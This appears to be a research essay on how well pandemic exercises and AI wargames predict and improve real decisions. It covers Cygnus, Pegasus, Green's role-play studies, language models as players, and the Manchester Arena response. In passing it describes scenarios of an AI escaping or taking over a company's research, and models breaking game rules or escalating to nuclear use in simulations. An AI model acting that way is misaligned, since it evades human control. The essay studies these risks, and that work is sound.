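In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian countries' responses. This is some of the best evidence that leaving an action unfinished did harm, though it doesn't show how much. Alice's participants were thinking about dozens of cases, so even a completed plan would have needed a huge expansion. At Alice's ratio of 13 contacts per case, 5,000 new cases a day would mean tracing 65,000 new contacts a day.

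Most people outside the health agencies didn't know about the work, so they couldn't have rescued it. The government has no record of a minister receiving the Alice report before December 2020. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of the exercise through the inquiry in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said councils would have planned differently had they known quarantine might be important. Cygnus was almost as secret. Only eight of 42 local emergency forums took part, and the public first saw the report after a leak to the Guardian, which BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020) covered in May. Because the exercises were secret, the organisers avoided the early conspiracy theories that Event 201 attracted, but councils and care homes didn't get useful findings.

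### The wrong pandemic, or the wrong questions

Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat and that giving it priority was understandable, but she objects that planners effectively left out other diseases.

Crimson Contagion complicates this explanation, because its findings on masks, money and leadership applied to COVID-19 almost unchanged even though it also used influenza. The choice of disease seems to matter more when it determines which responses the players consider than when the exercise examines who is in charge and what supplies are in stock.

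Cygnus narrowed those responses further by starting in the seventh week of Britain's response, when the virus was already widespread. If cases double every week, as in Event 201, an outbreak is 64 times as large in its seventh week as in its first. Participants could practise coping with a surge of patients but not preventing it, and the health department says it did not design Cygnus to find ways of stopping widespread transmission. The AI Futures Project's exercise is similarly limited because it opens after China has stolen the leading company's model.

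Exercise Alice covered testing and quarantine, but only for a small outbreak. Exercise Cygnus simulated a pandemic but skipped the stage at which those measures help most. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease spreading as widely as influenza. No British exercise before COVID-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

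Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would probably have helped care homes and hospitals, whose need for extra capacity was similar in influenza and COVID-19 pandemics. But it would still have left a large gap, because it wouldn't have produced a national testing system. Cygnus failed both because the government didn't finish implementing the lessons and because the exercise omitted some of the decisions that COVID-19 required.

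These gaps predated 2016. Officials had already recorded the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a plan for care homes after Exercise Shipshape, which dealt with SARS, in 2003. Hallett writes that exercise reports became "an end in themselves". Officials in a new exercise could then learn the same lesson that an earlier group had learned and forgotten.

Hallett believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises. This seems likely for testing and social care, though we can't know what would have happened. The comparison with South Korea supports acting on lessons more than holding exercises, since South Korea built much of its testing and hospital capacity after a real MERS outbreak. A real outbreak gives a government stronger reasons to spend money than a three-day exercise does.

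### Preparations that helped

Some of the work after Cygnus was useful in 2020. Officials had drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament passed the act within a week, and having a draft almost certainly saved time. The act made it easier to bring in extra health staff and run essential services, a problem Cygnus had raised. The draft was much less help with lockdowns, which Cygnus had left out, and ministers ordered the first one in England under an older public health law.

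The government had also improved its plans for managing large numbers of deaths and set up a group to advise on moral and ethical questions. It held research contracts that scientists could activate as soon as a pandemic began. After Cygnus, officials widened three of them to cover other dangerous infectious diseases and activated one, on communication with the public, for COVID-19. The prison service used plans from the Cygnus programme early in the pandemic.

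Most of these preparations had someone responsible for them, led to a finished product, and would work for more than one disease. A contract that covers only influenza is useless in a coronavirus pandemic. Widening the contracts to cover any dangerous infection would have added little to the cost of keeping them on file, so it was worth doing almost regardless of which disease came next.

Yellowhammer took staff from pandemic planning, but it also helped pandemic preparation in some ways. Two ministers told the inquiry that it had brought in about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy, and the inquiry heard that it had improved medicine stocks and knowledge of supply chains. One of the ministers, Oliver Dowden, said it had made the country "match fit". He had been responsible for some of that work and so had a reason to see it favourably, but extra staff and medicines are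 useful in almost any emergency.

### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's next national pandemic exercise corrected several of these faults. Exercise Pegasus took place on three days in September and October 2025, and the government called it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency forums. According to the ministerial statement, the scenario was a new enterovirus spreading from a fictional island, and the three days covered emergence, containment and mitigation in turn (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

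This design made participants practise the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped, and it freed them from plans written only for influenza. The government also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

On 25 March 2026, less than five months after the third day of Pegasus, the government published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on early findings from the exercise and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. Its measures include a draft bill for different kinds of pandemic, stronger services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory supplies, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the strategy. The NHS is helping to write a response plan that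 covers different routes of transmission, starting with airborne diseases.

The government has been slower to publish the full findings. Hallett recommended a public report within three months of each exercise and, within six, an action plan naming who would do what. The Pegasus report was therefore due by the end of January 2026, counting from the exercise's third day. That month, the government told the House of Lords that it would publish the report in the winter, after the recovery phase (Parallel Parliament, 2026). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so.

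Until the report comes out, it is hard to tell how much Pegasus added. The strategy also draws on the pandemic and the inquiry, and officials already knew before the 2025 exercise that Britain should be able to test large numbers of people. The full report could show which weaknesses the participants found for the first time, and the action plan should show whether someone is now responsible for fixing each one.

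## How far players' choices predict what real leaders would do

Some of an exercise's findings don't depend on how realistically the players behave. Crimson Contagion revealed that HHS had no way to direct other departments, which was true regardless of who played. But concluding from a game that companies won't hold back a dangerous model, or that a country losing the AI race will attack, means predicting what real leaders would do. Such a prediction is only as good as the match between the players' choices and the ones leaders would make. The AI exercises produced players' choices in quite different ways.

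| Exercise | Who played | Who set the AI's behaviour | What settled the outcome | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Students, researchers, and staff of think tanks, insurers and AI companies | The dice, in a safety roll at deployment | Dice and the facilitator's judgement | Stolen AI secrets, late negotiations, no delay before deployment |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers, congressional staffers, journalists and others | One player, with values drawn by dice | The facilitator's quick rulings | Cyberattacks in every game, superintelligence in most |
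| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | RAND's script | The same script, whatever the players advised | Advice that depended on the culprit, no means of shutting down infected machines |
| RAND Europe's cyber sessions | 15 to 20 officials in each of three countries | The script | The script | Doubt about when cyberattacks become a national crisis |

### Where the recurring findings came from

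A simple way to trace a finding to its source is to ask whether it would survive if one thing about the exercise were changed. Several findings wouldn't, because they follow largely from the rules or the scenario. These include the thefts and slow governments in Intelligence Rising, the cyberattacks in the AI Futures game and the attention RAND's players gave to attribution. The designers may well be right about all of this, but the games didn't test it.

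Other findings came from the players themselves. In Robot Insurgency, players realized without prompting from the script that a response suited to a Chinese attack would rule out the response suited to a rogue AI. In Intelligence Rising, teams treated a cyberattack as a smaller breach of norms than a military one and put off serious negotiation until the last round, though no rule required either. These results are more informative about how people behave, but they cover only the people who took part.

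The views players in Ottawa and in Intelligence Rising held about China and the United States probably depended mostly on who was invited. Either exercise could easily produce a different result if run in Beijing.

No Intelligence Rising team delayed deployment. This result reflects both the players' free choices and the game's rules, which gave teams no benefit for waiting.

Better notes would make this sorting easier. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) summarises the wargame researcher Downes-Martin, who thinks organisers are wrong to record players' decisions as the main result, because the reasoning behind them is worth more. If notetakers write only "the company deployed", a reader can't tell why. If they also record that the player expected the rival to deploy on Friday anyway, the reader can tell that competition drove the decision and can ask whether a real company would face the same pressure.

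### Why agreement between the exercises adds little

Several exercises suggest that governments notice advanced AI too late and that competition makes companies less careful. But several of them share ideas and some of the same people, so they are not fully independent evidence. Intelligence Rising's facilitators swapped lessons for years, the Washington session reused the scenario of *AI 2027*, and RAND designed both the American and the European exercises. At least one person who played the AI Futures game had also played a different AI wargame. Funders who worry about the same risks can also influence which disasters people rehearse.

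Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will notice too late. Suppose also that an exercise would show governments noticing too late 80% of the time if that is true and, because designers like such scenarios, 40% of the time if it is false. One such result would raise the reader's estimate to 67%, and three from unrelated designers and players would raise it to 89%. If the exercises share an assumption that makes them always come out alike, running more of them would leave the estimate at 67%.

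Agreement between exercises is stronger evidence when their organisers and players differ. RAND's American players wanted an independent way to check a developer's claims when they heard that a company had reached AGI, and European officials wanted one when they had to rely on what FlowGPT's developer told them. Participants in an Ottawa exercise that RAND didn't design reached a related conclusion when they discussed a country that others merely believed to have superintelligence. This agreement doesn't prove that real leaders would respond the same way, but one team's habits are less likely to explain it.

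### Green's test of role-play against real decisions

None of this settles whether role-players choose as the real people would. The best direct test comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who compared role-play with real decisions. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator that had its executives play the managers of rival firms before a change in the market. The role-play conflicted so much with the executives' beliefs that they ignored the result. Contact's trading manager later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future".

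One remembered success is weak evidence, so Green chose six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise and disguised some of them. In one, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them far less than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Five people took part in each simulation, two for management, two for the union and one as mediator. Each player read their role and then a description of the dispute. They negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time, and had to accept the mediator if they had not settled within 30 minutes. They then marked which of the listed outcomes matched their own, and 18 of the 22 groups chose the one that had occurred in the real dispute.

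Green gave the same material to students, who forecast using their unaided judgement, and to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. Neither group acted out the conflicts. Across the six conflicts, role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and the students 28%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

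*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which the opposing side had been absent. The combined results for eight conflicts are below. Each role-play forecast is the decision of a whole group.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
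| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners dispute revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A phone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee contests a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
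| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, role-players would come out ahead every time with a probability of about 0.4% (0.5^8). The individual percentages are rough, since each of the three new conflicts had only ten groups and one group moves the figure by ten points. Combining the groups' decisions made the predictions much more accurate. The groups' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

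Before hearing the results, 77 academics, managers, police educators and others guessed how accurate each group would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for novice role-players, the reverse of the actual ranking.

Role-playing's advantage seems to come from the interaction between players. In a later study of nine conflicts, Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked people to predict decisions by thinking hard about how each party saw the situation. This didn't improve their accuracy, but novices who played the roles and interacted with each other matched the real decision 60% of the time. A company that wants to know how a rival will react to a delayed launch should therefore have someone play the rival and argue with the other players, instead of asking its own strategists to imagine the rival's view.

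This favours exercises with opposing players, such as Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures game. No one plays China in RAND's format, so the players' predictions of how Beijing would respond are closer to unaided judgement. But RAND's players do interact as the heads of departments with different interests, which resembles the steel company case, where all the players sat on one management committee and 59% of the groups were right. Green's results therefore support using RAND's format to predict what a committee would recommend more than they support using it to predict what an adversary would do.

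### Chosen conflicts and familiar ones

Critics of the 2002 study, including the forecasting researcher Paul Goodwin and a group led by Ido Erev, suggested that game theorists forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. In response, Green used three new conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on the new cases, compared with 63% for role-players. Green acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample and that nobody can show they are representative.

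Another worry is that researchers pick cases that are interesting because experts got them wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) checked for this by comparing conflicts whose outcomes were fairly obvious to unaided judges with conflicts whose outcomes were not. Role-play cut errors by about half in both groups. Armstrong was not neutral, having collected 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study and told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt with reviewers' substantive concerns. However, Armstrong rightly asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

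The lists of options are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the 62% figure elsewhere, because Green compiled most of them after the conflicts were over. Someone who knows the outcome can unintentionally leave out an option that seemed plausible at the time, or describe the situation in a way that emphasizes the facts that turned out to matter. Every forecaster worked from the same lists and descriptions, so hindsight probably affected the methods' measured accuracy more than their ranking.

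All eight conflicts were also of familiar kinds. A student who has never negotiated a pay deal still knows what a strike is and roughly what each side stands to lose, but nobody has that kind of background for a company that finds its model has taken over its own research. Armstrong's 2001 review of role-playing concluded that the method predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. A jump in AI capability is a large change, but the parties would include several companies and governments and perhaps the AI itself. Role-play would probably do worse on an AI crisis than on a pay dispute, though nobody has measured how much worse.

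AI games also involve many decisions. If a game's ending depends on five decisions, and the players match the real leaders on each with 62% probability, independently of the others, they would match on all five only 9% of the time (0.62^5). So a group might predict quite well whether a company would call the government on the first day, but be almost no help in predicting whether the crisis would end in a treaty or a war. Organisers tend to publicise the endings, even though they are the least reliable part of the game.

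Role-play can reveal a serious risk even when its most common outcome is not what happens. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher Wiley, which ended with the contract being cancelled. Most role-play groups reached an agreement, but 42% of the role-plays ended in cancellation. Unaided judges put the chance of cancellation at 12%. Someone who had seen the 42% figure would have had reason to prepare for it. AI exercises could provide similar warnings if their organisers published how often each outcome occurred.

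### Whether experts play differently from students

If students playing generals make much the same choices as real generals, organisers can recruit cheaply and run more games. Green's role-players were mostly students recruited for convenience, and they did well. But there is very little direct evidence on how experienced people play the same roles.

The available evidence comes mainly from the nurses' dispute. Green recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, and put them in two groups. Both groups chose the real outcome, as did 16 of the other 20, but two groups are far too few to show a difference in accuracy. Most of the other players finished in 45 minutes to an hour, while the experienced groups were still arguing after an hour and a half and chose the outcome they thought they would have reached. If this is typical,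 a game with half-hour rounds may push experts into deals they would hold out against in reality.

In the steel company case, Green gave some groups a chairman who was a "natural leader" and put people good with numbers in the financial and planning roles. Five of those eight groups predicted correctly, compared with five of the other nine. Matching players to roles made no visible difference there either.

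There is much more evidence that expertise doesn't help people forecast decisions as outside observers. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and neither set was much better than guessing. Game theorists with more than five years' experience were right less often than newer ones, 29% against 38%. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts could reach 45% by working systematically from similar past conflicts, but this method is of little use when hardly any exist. Because these results concern people predicting what others will do, they can't establish that a student and a cabinet secretary would make the same choice when each plays the secretary.

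Experience may matter more in AI crises than it did in Green's cases, because it determines which options a player knows about. Green gave everyone a list of possible outcomes. In an AI exercise, the players have to think of the options themselves, and a player who doesn't know that the president can use a certain law won't use it. Inexperienced players could therefore make a government look more helpless than it is. Experienced players might overestimate the government by assuming that a procedure works because it is written down.

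The existing AI exercises could tell us more. RAND, for one, could probably compare officials' and analysts' recommendations using notes it already has.

### Anthropic's delay and the game in which nobody waited

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team waited. A real company has since done so, though the comparison is rough. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

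Anthropic faced a different choice from the players, so its decision doesn't refute the game. It delayed training a model that didn't exist yet, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. The nearest equivalent in the game is a pause in an early round, which players did sometimes choose. OpenAI's pause in August was similar.

The pause on general release is closer to the game's final choice, since it can hold back models the company has already built. But Anthropic is waiting for better protection against misuse, whereas the players had to worry that the system itself was unsafe. The players also risked more by waiting, since a team could lose the whole game, while a company that releases a model two months late loses some customers and can try to win them back.

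How a company handles a delay that sets it back only a little is weak evidence of how it would handle one that sets it back a lot. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Suppose a company that would stop at the brink has a 60% chance of announcing a delay like this one, and a company that would race ahead has a 40% chance, since it gives up little and may gain some goodwill. Someone who was 50% confident that the company would stop should then move only to 60% after the announcement.

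So this one case neither confirms nor refutes the finding about the last round. It does count against the broader claim that AI companies never slow down for safety, but the facilitators didn't make that claim. A closer test would involve a company with a finished model, a documented doubt about whether it is safe, and a rival about to release something comparable. Under the policy that Axios reported in February, Anthropic would not pause development if a rival were about to release a comparable model. If it waited anyway, that would be strong evidence against the game's prediction.

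### Language models as players

Forty-three games is a lot for this field but very few for an experiment. Language models can play every role in a game overnight for little money, which raises the question of whether they could stand in for people. League and Dawson tried this in a nuclear crisis wargame where AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They describe it in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks.

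League and Dawson ran three versions of the game. In the first, the AI players set their own goals, and the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

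This surprised them because Kenneth Payne's earlier study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of its simulations. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed such escalation on models' training text, which covers deterrence and coercion much more than de-escalation. League and Dawson suggest that the objective given to the players could be responsible instead. They caution that they ran each version only a few times and that their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, so they can't tell which change mattered.

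Their result is still a useful hint about games with human players. If one sentence about objectives can turn a peaceful game into a nuclear one, there is more reason to try Intelligence Rising without its victory conditions.

The evidence so far on whether models behave like people is discouraging. Payne's paper summarises a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models in a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and changed their behaviour a lot depending on how the scenario was framed. It also describes a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this was disastrous, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to the opponent. Choosing a model therefore matters in much the same way as choosing human players. The concern predates language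 models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 2021 finding that computer assistance made wargame play more rational but also led to more nuclear use.

A CIA team and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, had the same difficulty with Snow Globe, a system that uses language models to play and referee open-ended wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small model kept drifting towards diplomatic negotiation, even when its assigned character wouldn't have. A larger model did this less. Both are far behind the models of late 2026, so newer models may not have this fault, but an organiser still has to check whether a model's choices fit its character or reflect the model's own tendencies.

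Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models will solve the problem. Human players hold grudges, like some players more than others, forget things and know less than a model does, which makes their decisions more like those of a real crisis. A model may also treat the game as a problem to optimise and break rules to succeed. Cohen is probably right that a model is a poor substitute when researchers want to know how members of a tired cabinet would get on with each other. The objection is weaker when they want to know how a change in the rules affects play, because the model's oddities are present both before and after the change. But the oddities cancel out only if the model reacts to the change roughly as people would.

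Games that are easy to repeat have an advantage when comparing teams' choices under different rules. Suppose 60% of teams would deploy an unsafe system under the ordinary rules and 30% would if the game guaranteed two more rounds. With ten games of each kind, the typical chance error in the measured difference is about 21 percentage points, so the organisers could easily miss the effect or greatly exaggerate it. With 500 games of each kind, the error falls to about 3 points, but no one will recruit enough officials to play that many games.

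Running a game many times with language models doesn't correct a bias that every run shares. If a model cooperates too readily, a thousand games will measure its behavior precisely but still overestimate how much people would cooperate. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that models playing different people express opinions that are too similar, so the results may also vary too little. It also cites a review of 35 studies that used such simulated people. In 15 of them, the only support for the simulation's realism was that the results looked plausible. The main effects in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) held up across repeated games and different models, but the paper still treats the method as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a replacement for experiments with people.

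The sensible approach is to use AI models to explore many versions of a game, then check the results with human players. An organiser could have several different models play hundreds of versions of Intelligence Rising, varying the number of rounds, the victory conditions and how easy it is to verify a treaty. If one change matters across all the models, the organiser could then spend the budget for human players on testing it. A model can also play a single role in a game with people. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, fifteen NATO attachés and military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. The organisers told the model to weigh Russia's priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation before each move, so they partly shaped how Russia played, but real military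 officers made NATO's decisions.

Researchers could also run Green's test on AI models. The eight original conflicts would be a poor choice because the answers are in published papers that may be in a model's training data. Green recommended using unresolved conflicts, which would solve this problem and remove the doubts about lists compiled afterwards. Researchers could have students, officials and several models each play out the same pending disputes, then publish the predictions before anyone knows the results. A few of those disputes should be about AI, such as whether a company will release a model it has delayed.

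## Whether rehearsal has been shown to improve real decisions

An exercise can be worth running even if its players' choices are a poor predictor of what real leaders would do, as long as the players handle a later crisis better. Studies provide fairly good evidence that exercises leave people feeling more prepared, and that teams do better at a task after reviewing their last attempt. Evidence from real emergencies is scarce and comes mostly from health services. No study appears to show that rehearsal improved a strategic decision like the ones AI companies and governments are preparing for.

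### From satisfied players to a better response

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest. The examples use the invented company that didn't know which official to call.

| Evidence | Example | How much exists |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Players say the exercise was useful. | A great deal |
| Knowledge and confidence | Players can name the official and feel ready to call. | A lot, mostly from straight after an exercise |
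| Corrected plans | The company adopts a reporting threshold and a named contact. | Many lists of gaps, but much less on whether anyone closed them |
| Performance in a later drill | In a surprise drill, staff reach the official within an hour. | Many experiments with small teams, few if any with senior leaders |
| Performance in a real crisis | Staff reach the official when a model has really escaped. | A few studies, mostly of responders' own opinions |

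Good results on the weaker measures are easy to get. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of players in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed after a tabletop exercise that they were better prepared for a health emergency. They may well have been right, but people can also feel reassured by incomplete preparations, as Matt Hancock was by the unfinished work after Exercise Cygnus.

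*What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* by Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), the broadest review of health exercises, covers 86 studies, about three quarters of them American. Straight after an exercise, players knew more about emergency procedures, understood their own and their partners' roles better, and felt more competent. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies covered long-term effects on people's work or a real emergency, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted or improved a response.

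Participants' confidence is a doubtful measure of an exercise's value, because a good exercise should sometimes lower it. RAND's players discovered that they had no way to shut down infected machines, which should not have made them more confident about handling a robot attack.

Newer work has not shown whether rehearsal improves real decisions. In *What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners' emergency response learning?*, Waring, Skryabina and colleagues (2021) describe research on whether staff learn from exercises as limited. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published between January 2013 and June 2024, but they were looking for good ways to run exercises rather than evidence that exercises work.

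According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had exercised together reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. This is the countries' own judgement of exercises they had put effort into. The article also reports that players rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, the benefit that organisations in the 2017 review reported most often.

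### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

The most detailed evidence from a real emergency comes from Manchester. In March 2017 the city's health services held two exercises, a week apart, to test a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. In Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time to sort and treat 187 casualties from an imaginary suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport.

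On 22 May, less than two months later, a suicide bomber attacked the crowd leaving a concert at Manchester Arena. The bomb killed 22 people, and more than 100 others needed hospital treatment.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (*The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. They also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Of those surveyed, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

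The two groups differed clearly on only one of the 18 main measures. People who had taken part in exercises felt that their own training had prepared them better, with an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in a thousand comparisons, so it is probably real even though the researchers made 18. The people who had taken part in exercises didn't rate their own performance or their organisation's coordination significantly higher, and they were no clearer about their roles.

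The exercises may still have helped. Both groups worked in the same hospitals that night, under the same plan. One doctor said that colleagues who had missed the exercises were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If staff who did the exercises help everyone around them, a comparison between colleagues will miss much of the benefit. The comparison could also exaggerate the benefit, since people who already take emergencies seriously may be more likely to sign up.

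Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended the real-time exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Only 5 of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise said the same about it. The samples are tiny, and the tabletop exercise was mainly for commanders, while most respondents did hands-on work. Organisers of AI exercises, who mostly rely on discussion, would still be unwise to assume that talking through a shutdown prepares staff as well as carrying one out.

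### An unfinished plan that worked

The interviews are more informative than the ratings because people described specific things they had done differently. One person kept operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries because they had learned in the exercise that this could save lives. Staff had also fixed some simple problems with the blood supply in the weeks between the exercise and the attack.

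The most important change concerned the casualty plan, which was still a draft on the night of the bombing. One interviewee said that nobody would have chosen to use it without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. The plan set out in advance how many patients each hospital should expect, so ambulance controllers didn't have to ring around asking for beds.

The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, later accepted that the draft plan had worked well. Ambulances took casualties to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, where staff were waiting for them. Saunders was otherwise very critical of the emergency response, and was concerned about how long the injured waited before leaving for hospital.

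This is the strongest case of successful rehearsal in the research covered here. It links an exercise to a specific decision in a real crisis, and someone with no stake in the exercise judged the plan favourably. Its main weakness is that only one person's account supports the claim that nobody would have used the plan without the exercise.

Conditions were also unusually favourable. The exercise had featured the same kind of attack as the real one, with a similar number of casualties, and the staff still remembered it. One responder, who had panicked for a couple of minutes before finding a card with instructions, wasn't sure the response would have gone as well six months after the training. Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence", which overstates what a survey and interviews can provide. Three of the five researchers had worked for the department that delivered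 the exercises, though not on the delivery teams.

### The police had rehearsed too

Greater Manchester Police had also practised for such an attack, with a much worse result. The force's plans put a single inspector, the force duty officer, in initial command of any major incident. During Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack on a shopping centre in May 2016, the duty officer was overwhelmed. The same year, an official inspector warned an assistant chief constable that the duty officer could be overwhelmed in a real attack and that the problem needed urgent attention, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022).

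In July 2016 the police took part in another exercise, Sherman. The Independent reported from the inquiry's hearings that the exercise simulated an attack in the City Room, the arena foyer where the bomber struck ten months later.

On the night of the bombing, the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, had too much to do, and within 26 minutes was difficult to reach by phone. Sexton had declared Operation Plato, the response to a marauding armed terrorist, but didn't tell the ambulance and fire services. They therefore couldn't assess the risks with the police, and only three paramedics went into the City Room to treat the injured.

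Saunders called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity". In Greater Manchester Police's statement on the inquiry's report (2022), the chief constable accepted this and admitted that the force had not acted on lessons from exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

Sexton disputed part of this account, telling the inquiry that he deliberately kept Operation Plato from the other services because they might have withdrawn their staff from the City Room. If that were true, more help in the control room might not have changed the decision. Saunders rejected this and found that Sexton had overlooked the call because of the workload. The inquiry also concluded that one of the 22 people who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better, though that finding covers all the services' mistakes.

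The hospitals and the police both found real problems through their exercises. The hospitals could act on theirs more easily because the people who noticed a problem with the blood supply could often fix it themselves. Senior police leaders would have had to reorganise the control room to relieve the duty officer, and they left the problem alone for a year. An AI company should expect the same difference, since its engineers can correct a faulty shutdown procedure the next day but can't give anyone besides the chief executive the power to authorise a shutdown.

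The inquiry's evidence also fits an earlier review of British emergencies since 1986, which Kevin Pollock wrote four years before the bombing. *Manchester*, an article from the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh, quotes the review. Pollock found that organisations were not changing their policies and practice enough to prevent the same failures from recurring.

### Hurricane Pam

The United States had an even larger warning before Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004, officials from about 50 federal, state, local and voluntary organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, forced more than a million people to leave and destroyed at least half a million buildings. Thirteen months after the exercise, Katrina flooded most of the city, and well over a thousand people died.

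The players had worked on many of the right problems, including search and rescue, shelter and medical care. But they hadn't finished the plans, and FEMA cancelled most of the follow-up workshops planned for the first half of 2005. A Senate committee later found that the agency had said it couldn't pay the travel expenses of less than $15,000. Officials also knew that roughly 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car, but they still had no working plan to evacuate them all when Katrina approached.

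The Hurricane Pam exercise helped with parts of the response to Katrina. Louisiana opened emergency medical centres on university campuses, much as the players had planned, and the medical response might have been worse without the exercise. Exercises seem to have helped most where they led to specific arrangements that people could carry out, as in Manchester and in some of the British work after Exercise Cygnus.

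### What the experiments on debriefing measured

Researchers have tested the debrief much more thoroughly than the rest of an exercise. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples containing 2,136 teams or individuals. Those who debriefed did better by an average of 0.67 standard deviations.

The average team with a debrief would outperform about 75% of teams without one. If someone picked one team of each kind at random, the team with the debrief would do better about 68% of the time. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement. Their percentages match changes in rank, here from the middle of the comparison group to the 75th percentile, rather than increases in scores. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54, which would still put the average team with a debrief ahead of about 71%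 of teams without one.

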